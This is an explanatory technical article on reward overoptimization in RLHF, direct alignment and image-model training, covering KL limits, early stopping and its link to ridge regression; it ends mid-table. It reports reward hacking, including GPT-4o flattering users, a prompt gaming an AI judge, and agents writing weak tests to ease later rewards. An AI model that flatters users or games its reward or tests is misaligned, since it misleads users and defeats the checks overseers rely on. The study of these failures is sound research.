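# Limiting optimization steps, gradient depth and planning horizon to prevent reward overoptimization

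## What is reward overoptimization, and what kinds of limit are proposed?

Reward overoptimization is a failure that occurs when a machine-learning system trains on an imperfect measure of quality. At first, the measured score (the proxy reward) and the quality it stands for (the true reward) usually improve together, but past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) defines overoptimization as under way if a model's average proxy reward, Ĵ, rises from one update to the next while its average true reward, J, falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses essentially the same definition and treats the effect as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

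Goodhart's law was applied to people before it was applied to machines. English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The true reward was getting help to patients quickly, and the proxy was the recorded response time. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, an audit reported in 2006 found that six of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded their times inaccurately. Some started the clock late, and some changed a call's urgency category after the job was over, neither of which gets an ambulance to a patient sooner.

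A comparable case occurred in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an exchange in which a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied with admiration. This kind of training uses people's ratings as the proxy, so it can reinforce flattery if raters reward warmth and confidence more than accuracy.

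Reward hacking, which is distinct from overoptimization, is behaviour that scores well on the proxy by exploiting its flaws. It can happen without any fall in true reward. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying words the judge scored highly, while the system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change.

Overoptimization also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model has improved at earning the proxy reward on both. The problem, as Lambert points out, is that the metric was never quite right. Early stopping, which means ending training before the proxy objective has converged, is a standard remedy for overfitting, but that doesn't mean it works when the metric is wrong.

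### How a language model comes to have a proxy reward

Most of the evidence on language models comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions and keep a frozen copy of it. The copy is the reference policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and here an action is a whole response to a prompt.
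2. People read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, trains on those comparisons until it can give any response a single number. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that response A beats response B at 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers A.
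4. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Human feedback covers only a small part of what a model can write. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose method later systems followed, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the final step, according to Lambert. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of what goes wrong outside that sample. If the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model will score length itself, and step 4 can produce answers far longer than any rater saw, past the point where extra words help.

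Replacing human raters still leaves a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an AI judge has its own blind spots, and that an automatic checker for mathematics or code tests only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

True reward is also hard to measure, because asking people to rate thousands of responses at every stage of training costs too much. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and tracked both the gold and proxy scores. Because their true reward is itself a model's output, the results can't show any gap between the gold model and real human intent.

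### How far has the policy moved?

Researchers usually track training by how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy, and their yardstick is KL divergence. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference policy. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: sample responses from the trained policy, work out for each how many times likelier it has become, and average the logarithms. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Putting all the probability on a response that used to appear one time in fifty costs log 50, or 3.9 nats.

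Most RLHF implementations in 2026 subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes the average of r(y) minus β times the divergence. A large weight β holds the policy near its starting point. The best policy for this penalized objective has an exact form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

This is exponential tilting, which reweights the reference policy's outputs by exp(t × reward), where t = 1/β measures the strength of the optimization.

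*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a three-response example to show how tilting a policy towards a proxy reward can go wrong. The reference policy gives two ordinary responses 49% of the time each, with true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6. The remaining 2% goes to a response with acceptability 0.4, which has the highest proxy reward because of a spurious feature. Average acceptability starts at 0.743. Proxy and true reward correlate positively under the reference policy, so a slight tilt improves the average. A strong enough tilt towards the same proxy moves nearly all the probability onto the rare bad response, and the average falls towards 0.4.

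Best-of-n sampling optimizes a proxy reward without training the model. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues raised n to 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning produces much larger divergences. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, and adding the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did.

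### Updates, and the backward pass inside each one

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the usual notation bundles together as θ. The gradient of the average reward lists, for every parameter, how fast the reward would change if that parameter moved slightly. One gradient step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that raises the reward:

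θ ← θ + η∇J,

where J is now whatever training maximizes (in practice the proxy) and η, the learning rate, is a small number. That is one update, and a training run consists of thousands of them.

Backpropagation computes the gradient. Suppose a chain of stages produces an output, with each stage taking the previous stage's result and the same parameters θ, and the reward is calculated at the end. At an early stage, θ affects the reward only through all the later stages, so by the chain rule its effect there is a product of the later stages' sensitivities. Backpropagation works backwards from the reward, multiplying in one sensitivity per stage, and adds up θ's contributions from every stage to get the full gradient.

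Training can send the reward's gradient back through a generated image, but not through a written response, because picking a word is a discrete choice and has no derivative. RLHF instead raises the probability of responses that scored well.

An image diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes it gradually. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50 denoising steps with the model Stable Diffusion 1.4. At step t the network takes the noisy image x_t, the text prompt and the noise level, and outputs an estimate ε of the noise. The sampler subtracts that estimate to get a guess at the clean picture, then mixes a smaller amount of noise back in:

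x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε)/α_t, and x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂₀ + σ_{t−1} ε.

The α and σ are fixed weights for picture and noise. After the last step, the picture is finished.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a sampler that adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the finished picture is a smooth function of the starting noise, the prompt and θ. The reward model that scores the picture is also a neural network, so a tiny change in a pixel makes a tiny, calculable change in the score. The reward is therefore differentiable with respect to θ, and the paper gives its gradient as a sum over denoising steps, as for the generic chain above.

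A naive backward pass through every denoising step would need about a terabyte of GPU memory, by one estimate. According to *ImageReFL* (2025), most implementations let gradients reach only the late denoising steps because a full pass is so computationally demanding. The truncation depth K is the number of final steps that the gradient passes through. Clark and colleagues set it by inserting a "stop-gradient" operation K steps before the end. The image passes forward through this operation unchanged, but the backward pass treats that image as a fixed input and goes no further. With K = 50 the gradient covers the whole chain, and with K = 1 it covers only the last step. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a method for video, uses K = 4 and describes the result as a biased estimate of the full gradient.

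### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The word "step" causes much of the confusion because it can mean a parameter update, a denoising stage within a single image, or an action in a longer task. A limit can apply to any of these, with very different effects.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | How far training carries the parameters from their starting values | The objective and the direction of each update | Reward training of any kind |
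| Truncation depth K | Which stages of the computation contribute to each update | The number of updates and the reward itself | Diffusion models with a differentiable reward |
| Planning horizon | Which later consequences count towards an action's reward | The number of updates, and any exploit that pays off at once | Agents that take many actions in sequence |

K, the number of final denoising steps the gradient passes through, is a separate control from the number of training updates. Clark and colleagues trained a K = 1 model for 10,000 updates on batches of 16 images, or 160,000 scored images in total. Even a gradient from the last step alone alters the whole denoising process, because all 50 steps share the same parameters. Clark and colleagues also combined the two controls by testing early stopping, as a remedy for overfitting to the reward, on runs that already had K = 1.

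Unlike the other limits, limiting the planning horizon changes the objective. A reinforcement-learning agent normally maximizes a discounted sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *POMRL* (2022) uses 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, which is about 10 actions at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Raising the discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best, and then change it back. In a toy problem from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right-hand branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, for a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². This value is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The left branch is best when γ is very small, the right branch when γ is in the middle of the range, and the left branch again when γ is close to 1.

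When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training of this kind to guard against multi-step reward hacking, its term for exploits that require at least two actions. In one of its tasks, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages weak tests, because they make the later reward easier to get. Training the test-writing action only on its immediate reward removes that incentive. This doesn't prevent sycophancy, since a flattering reply is rewarded after a single action. Standard RLHF for single replies has no horizon to shorten because, as Lambert explains, it treats the whole response as one action, usually with γ = 1.

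Truncation changes the accuracy of the gradient, whereas a shorter planning horizon removes later rewards from the goal. The two can look alike because denoising can be described as a sequence of 50 decisions. But the reward is given only once, for the finished picture, and every update is still meant to increase it, even with K = 1.

### What would make a limit principled?

A limit should count as principled if it bounds the loss of true reward under assumptions that someone can state and check. Slowing the rise of the proxy reward is not enough, because a smaller learning rate also does that, and with enough updates the run can still reach a similar result.

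A textbook inequality illustrates what it means to pass. If true reward always lies between 0 and 1, a policy within δ nats of the reference policy has an average true reward at most √(δ/2) below the reference's, whatever the proxy. Both assumptions are explicit, and developers can estimate δ from samples. At 0.02 nats the maximum loss is 0.1, which is a useful guarantee. At 2 nats, which best-of-16 sampling nearly reaches, the maximum loss is 1, the entire scale, so the guarantee is useless.

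Tighter bounds require some knowledge of the proxy's errors, which is a difficulty for limits on optimization. Wahi gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong about every response but harmless at any distance from the reference policy because it ranks all responses correctly. Conversely, a small move from the reference policy can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" that confines the policy without repairing the proxy, and notes that some recent large-scale training runs succeed without one. The same objection applies to a cap on updates, depth or horizon, each of which needs an argument that the proxy's harmful errors lie in the behaviour it rules out.

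## How does true quality change as a proxy is optimized further?

True reward often rises, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of this curve. They used a gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against the proxies, in most runs a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They scaled the gold scores so that the untrained policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

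One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Picking the best of 10 responses with a 12-million-parameter proxy gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. Gold scores also don't always match human preferences, since the pothole scored higher than the sponge but most people would prefer the sponge.

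### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a sets how fast true reward rises at first and b sets how strongly the damage builds up. Both coefficients depend on the method and on the proxy.

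The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still predicted the gold scores well when the experiment was later extended to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training, and it was kept because the alternatives tried fitted and extrapolated worse.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·exp(a/b − 1).

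Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients without listing the values, so the numbers here are illustrative. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400), with a gold score of 1.25. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 7.4 (55 nats), with a gold score of 1.48.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and for reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every proxy size. Because b appears in an exponent, a small change in it moves the peak a long way. In the example, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400. A KL budget tuned on one reward model could therefore be badly wrong for a slightly better or worse one.

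The formulas also show how much gain is lost by stopping too early or too late. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so a run that stops after x times the ideal number keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the best possible gain. A run keeps 85% of that gain if it stops at half the ideal number, 61% at twice the ideal number, and none at about 2.7 times. When the best stopping point is uncertain, it's therefore better to stop too early than too late.

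### A KL penalty did no better than stopping

A KL penalty is the usual alternative to stopping early. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Penalized runs levelled off at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalized run at that divergence, so the penalty did not steer the policy towards better responses. Stopping early also has much the same effect as a penalty in linear regression.

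The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score, so the gap between measured and true quality widened. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, and they mostly used the defaults. PPO also has a built-in restraint that discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without an explicit penalty were somewhat restrained. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why. The experiment is a good reason not to expect much from a penalty, but it is weak evidence that a penalty is exactly equivalent to stopping early.

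### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, because the two methods move away from the initial policy in different ways.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from ranking alone. If we rank all possible responses by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1, a single random response has a uniformly distributed percentile, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the earlier formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, for any proxy. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, going from 16 samples to 60,000 raises d only from 1.4 to 3.2.

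Reinforcement-learning updates accumulate. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, just as shifting a bell curve by m standard deviations produces a divergence of m²/2. Ten shifts of 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction give 0.5 nats, and twenty give 2 nats. If successive updates keep pushing the policy in roughly the same direction, the distance grows in proportion to the number of updates and the divergence grows with the square of that number, which is about what Gao and colleagues saw.

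KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect quality. Suppose a model opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Of course". Training it to always say "Sure" adds 0.69 nats without making the replies better or worse. Training that raises the rate of harmful replies from one in 10,000 to one in 100 adds only 0.04 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms and conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

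Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the two methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between the scores but reaches a higher gold peak. *RePO* (2025), which trains directly on preference pairs, keeps the reinforcement-learning formula but replaces d with the average margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

### Noise alone gives no downturn

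Whether a stop helps at all depends on what is wrong with the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both have normal distributions with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true reward is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so choosing a higher proxy score always raises the true reward on average, but by less than the increase in the score. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises on average by half the gain in the proxy score, and the rest of the gain is luck.

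In that equal-variance case, with X measured in standard deviations, best-of-n gives an average true reward of 1.09 at n = 10, 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. Raising n from 10 to 100 adds 0.69, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.52. The gains shrink but true reward never falls, so stopping early here saves computation but gives lower quality.

Gold scores did fall in their experiments, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't be the full explanation. They mainly suspect that the proxy fails on responses unlike those it was trained on, as with a reward model that has learned to score length. They attribute the b term mostly to such failures, and think noise explains why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score. The normal distribution is also an idealization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* checked the gold scores of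 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

True reward can follow other curves when the proxy has other kinds of error. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possibilities for methods such as best-of-n: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly picks the responses the proxy ranks highest, so true reward approaches the true reward of those few responses. There is no need to limit n if they are the best responses available, but if they are exploits, sampling more will eventually lower true reward.

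Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, which would make the best n easy to search for. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If average true reward goes up, down and up again along the proxy's ranking, the curve can do the same. The conclusion holds when true reward has at most one turning point along that ranking.

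### Decline without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on the human comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The policy then carries an implicit reward,

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference policy π₀. With no separate score to exploit, overoptimization might seem impossible, but it happens anyway.

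In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As β got smaller and the policies moved further from the reference model, this win rate rose and then fell.

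The decline also appeared within a single pass over the data. Loosely constrained runs did best after about a quarter of the pass, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. With 128 comparisons per update, a quarter of a pass is only about 180 updates, so these runs peaked shortly after the learning rate finished its 150-update warmup. Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates at only a few checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

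They attribute this to the training loss, which compares only the responses in the dataset and leaves the rest of the probability unconstrained. Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A over B and the other B over A. An even split between A and B gives the lowest possible loss, but so does putting all the probability on C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial decision problem, all three algorithms moved a lot of probability onto sequences absent from the data.

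This also means that the usual training statistics are poor indicators of true quality. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate, so a developer who wants to stop training at the peak needs a separate measure of quality.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. True quality therefore also rises and then falls in direct alignment, but the data aren't enough to determine the exact shape of the curve.

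In direct alignment, the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined at all. In the 2022 experiments, however, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The likely reason for the difference is that in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. Larger proxies held up better in the 2022 experiments too.

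### Later tests with language models

The 2022 experiments used OpenAI's models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a similar test with open models, using a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million and a gold model with 7 billion. After a single round of PPO training, the gold score turned negative beyond roughly 200 nats.

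They then collected new comparisons on the trained policy's own responses, retrained the proxy and trained the policy again, for four rounds in total. The best recipe pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy from its original state each time. With this recipe, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round, and most methods gained little after the third.

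Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit of this kind. If a and b stay constant, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The prediction doesn't account for improvements in the proxies, which also got better from round to round in the pooled recipe.

The damage from stopping optimization too late can be hard to undo. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy failed to recover after overoptimizing a second time, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging the overoptimized policy's parameters with those of its starting point helped, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

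*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and exponential tilting over the same samples, and found that the peak gold score depends on how many comparisons the proxy trained on. In one set of runs, it added randomness to the preference labels so that about a third differed from the gold model's ranking, and the results followed the same pattern slightly less closely. The paper didn't train a policy, so its results support the 2022 findings for selection among samples but can't show how many policy updates are safe.

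### Image models

Image experiments usually have no gold model that labelled the proxy's training data, so researchers judge the results by eye or with other scoring models. This makes it harder to locate where true quality peaks.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B for about 3,000 updates on various rewards. Training on an object detector's reward raised detection scores but lowered scores for human preference and aesthetic quality. Training on HPS, a model of human preferences, made the pictures oversaturated and less faithful to their prompts, and the metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 updates. Combining the two rewards only partly reduced these problems.

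Every run also produced deformities, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head. The rewards were nearly insensitive to these. HPS scored the clean image above the deformed one in 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance.

In the same experiments, however, all the trained models beat the untrained one on WISE, a separate benchmark. This was true even for realism, where the HPS-trained model scored 0.452 and the untrained model 0.355. Training had made the images worse by some measures and better by others, so whether a run is past its peak depends on the measure used.

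The training algorithm also matters. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), another run trained on HPS kept gaining reward while its image quality collapsed at around update 160. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each image's score with the scores of other images generated for the same prompt, then divides the differences by the spread of the group's scores. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 therefore produce the same training signal as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Once all the images score about the same, the policy is being trained on meaningless differences.

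A simple rule can also be a hackable proxy. *GARDO* (2025) describes a training run in which image quality fell as the model earned more reward for producing text that a recognition program could read.

Some runs end before true quality declines. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 updates against a new reward model and tracked PickScore, a preference model they had kept out of training. Both scores rose throughout. In longer runs they saw overoptimization, including out-of-place objects and drifting style.

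PickScore is a weak stand-in for true reward. In the researchers' own benchmark tests, it agreed with human choices 69.5% of the time, while the proxy agreed 71.5% of the time. A held-out score can still reveal proxy errors that it doesn't share, but it can't prove that quality is rising.

The two HPS runs used different base models and training set-ups, and they broke down about 1,000 updates apart. An update count that was safe in one run therefore can't be assumed safe in another.

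## Why does stopping gradient descent early act like a ridge penalty?

Gradient descent learns some patterns in its training data much faster than others. Stopping early leaves the slow patterns mostly unlearned, and a ridge penalty suppresses the same patterns. In linear regression, the two methods can be proved to match closely.

Each of n training examples has a list of features x and a target number y. A linear model predicts y as a weighted sum of the features, with weights β. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error,

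(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)².

With many features and noisy targets, these weights fit both the pattern and the noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ‖β‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared weights, to pull every weight towards zero. Early stopping starts gradient descent with all weights at zero and ends it before it reaches the minimum, without changing the error formula.

### One direction at a time

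Early stopping and the ridge penalty are easiest to compare in coordinates given by the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, where X is the table of features and n is its number of rows. In these coordinates, the error is a constant plus a separate parabola for each direction. Each parabola has the form s(b − b*)², where b is the weight along that direction, b* is its least-squares value, and s is the curvature, which is the average squared size of the data along that direction.

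Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A learning rate of 0.01 reaches t = 10 after 1,000 steps. With the usual factor of ½ in front of the error, the weight moves at a speed proportional to its remaining distance:

db/dt = s(b* − b), so b = (1 − e^(−ts)) b*.

Ridge minimizes s(b − b*)² + λb². Setting the derivative to zero gives

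b = s/(s + λ) · b*.

For a given stopping time t and ridge penalty λ, early stopping and ridge each reach a fixed fraction of the full fit in each direction, and the fraction is larger where the curvature s is larger. Setting λ = 1/t makes the ridge fraction ts/(1 + ts), so both fractions depend only on ts.

| ts | Fraction reached by stopping at t | Fraction reached by ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
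| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

Early stopping and ridge have almost the same effect in slow directions. In fast directions, the stopped run has essentially reached the unpenalized solution, while ridge is 9% short of it.

The match becomes exact if each direction has its own penalty, s/(e^(ts) − 1). This penalty is 0.95/t at ts = 0.1 but only 0.0005/t at ts = 10. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves a version of this result for ordinary gradient descent with almost any schedule of learning rates. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method for estimating hidden penalties from trained models on early-stopped least squares, because the exact penalty is known from theory in that case.

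### How much worse than ridge can stopping be?

Suppose the targets come from a true set of weights β₀ plus random noise, and let risk be the average squared distance between the fitted weights and β₀. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) proves that, at every t, the risk of the stopped run is at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge with λ = 1/t.

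The theorem allows any table of features, even one with more features than examples. The noise must average zero, which means the targets must be right on average. It must also have the same variance σ² in every example and be uncorrelated between examples.

The constant comes from comparing the two risks along a single direction with true weight β:

stopping: β² e^(−2ts) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−ts))²/s

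ridge: β²/(1 + ts)² + (σ²/n)(ts/(1 + ts))²/s

In each line, the first term is the part of the true weight that the fit has not yet reached, and the second is the noise it has absorbed. Early stopping always has the smaller first term, because e^(ts) is at least 1 + ts. It absorbs more noise because it reaches a larger fraction of the fit. That fraction is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, with the peak near ts = 1.8. The noise term contains the square of the fraction, so early stopping's noise term is at most about 1.686 times ridge's. The same bound therefore holds for the error in each direction and for the total error.

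In practice the gap is usually smaller. Ali and colleagues simulated 500 examples with 1,000 features, and the ratio of early stopping's risk to ridge's never went above 1.2164. With the best t and λ, early stopping's risk was 0.4% higher.

For predictions on new data, they could prove the bound only as an average over true weights with no preferred direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, but they needed stronger assumptions about the data, and their constant can exceed 1.69. They also found that a well-stopped run is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, but that ridge, even with the best λ, can be polynomially worse, meaning that its error shrinks as a smaller power of the sample size. This can happen when the true pattern lies mostly in fast directions, where ridge is slow to complete the fit.

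These guarantees apply to gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step. Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch at each step. Wu and colleagues show that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can be polynomially worse than ridge on some problems and polynomially better on others.

### When stopping doesn't help

Suppose the true weights have variance v and no preferred direction. Learning a larger fraction g of the fit along one direction recovers more of the true weight but absorbs more noise, for a total risk of v(1 − g)² + (σ²/n)g²/s. The best fraction is

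g = s/(s + λ*), where λ* = σ²/(nv).

This is the ridge formula, so a single ridge penalty λ* gives the ideal fraction in every direction. A single stopping time generally can't, because the fractions it produces follow a different curve. Stark and Steinberger (2025) proved in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* that stopping alone never quite matches the best ridge penalty, except in trivial cases.

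The formula also identifies three cases in which stopping early has no benefit:

- There is no noise. Then λ* is zero and the ideal is the full fit.
- The training objective already includes a ridge penalty of λ* or more. Even the finished fit then goes no further than the ideal in any direction, so stopping sooner only leaves it further short.
- The learning rate shrinks too fast. If the rate at step k is η/k², even infinitely many steps add up to only t = 1.64η, which may not be enough to reach the ideal fraction.

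Sonthalia and colleagues proved the last two cases and tested them on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with artificial targets, using six learning-rate schedules. With a penalty of 1.5λ*, error fell throughout training under every schedule. With no penalty, stopping early helped under most schedules, but not when the learning rate decayed exponentially.

Stark and Steinberger's result assumes that the true weights have no preferred direction. They point out that it fails if the true weights line up with the steepest direction. A run could then learn the whole pattern quickly, and anything it learned afterwards would be noise.

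### Beyond squared error

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, extended the link to any loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth (its slope changes at a limited rate). Run T steps of gradient descent with a small enough learning rate η, and set λ = 1/(ηT). Write f for the loss, θ₀ for the starting parameters and θ_T for the stopped ones. Then

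min over θ of [f(θ) + (λ/4)‖θ − θ₀‖²] ≤ f(θ_T) + (λ/4)‖θ_T − θ₀‖² ≤ min over θ of [f(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²].

The left-hand side is the best possible value for a ridge penalty of λ/4. The stopped run can't do better than this, but it does no worse than the best value for a penalty four times as large. This result is coarser than the one for least squares because it compares total scores instead of individual directions. But it covers logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper also has a version that uses KL divergence instead of squared distance, which is closer to policy training. For deep networks the equivalence is only a guide, because their loss isn't convex.

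### What if the target itself is wrong?

The least-squares guarantees compare the fit with the weights the data would give if the noise averaged out. In reward overoptimization, the proxy can be wrong even on average. Suppose the right weights are β₀, but because of a systematic flaw, the data would on average give β₀ + δ. In each direction, a stopped run then learns the same fraction, 1 − e^(−ts), of the right weight and of the flaw. The theorem of Ali and colleagues still applies, but it bounds the distance to β₀ + δ, not to β₀.

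If two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, stopping at t = 10 completes 99.995% of the fit in the fast direction and 9.5% in the slow one. Suppose the right weights are 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, and the flaw adds a spurious weight of 1 where the right weight is 0. Ignoring noise, the squared distance from the right weights is as follows.

| Where the flaw lies | No training | Stopped at t = 10 | Full training |
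|---|---|---|---|
| Slow direction (s = 0.01) | 1 | 0.009 | 1 |
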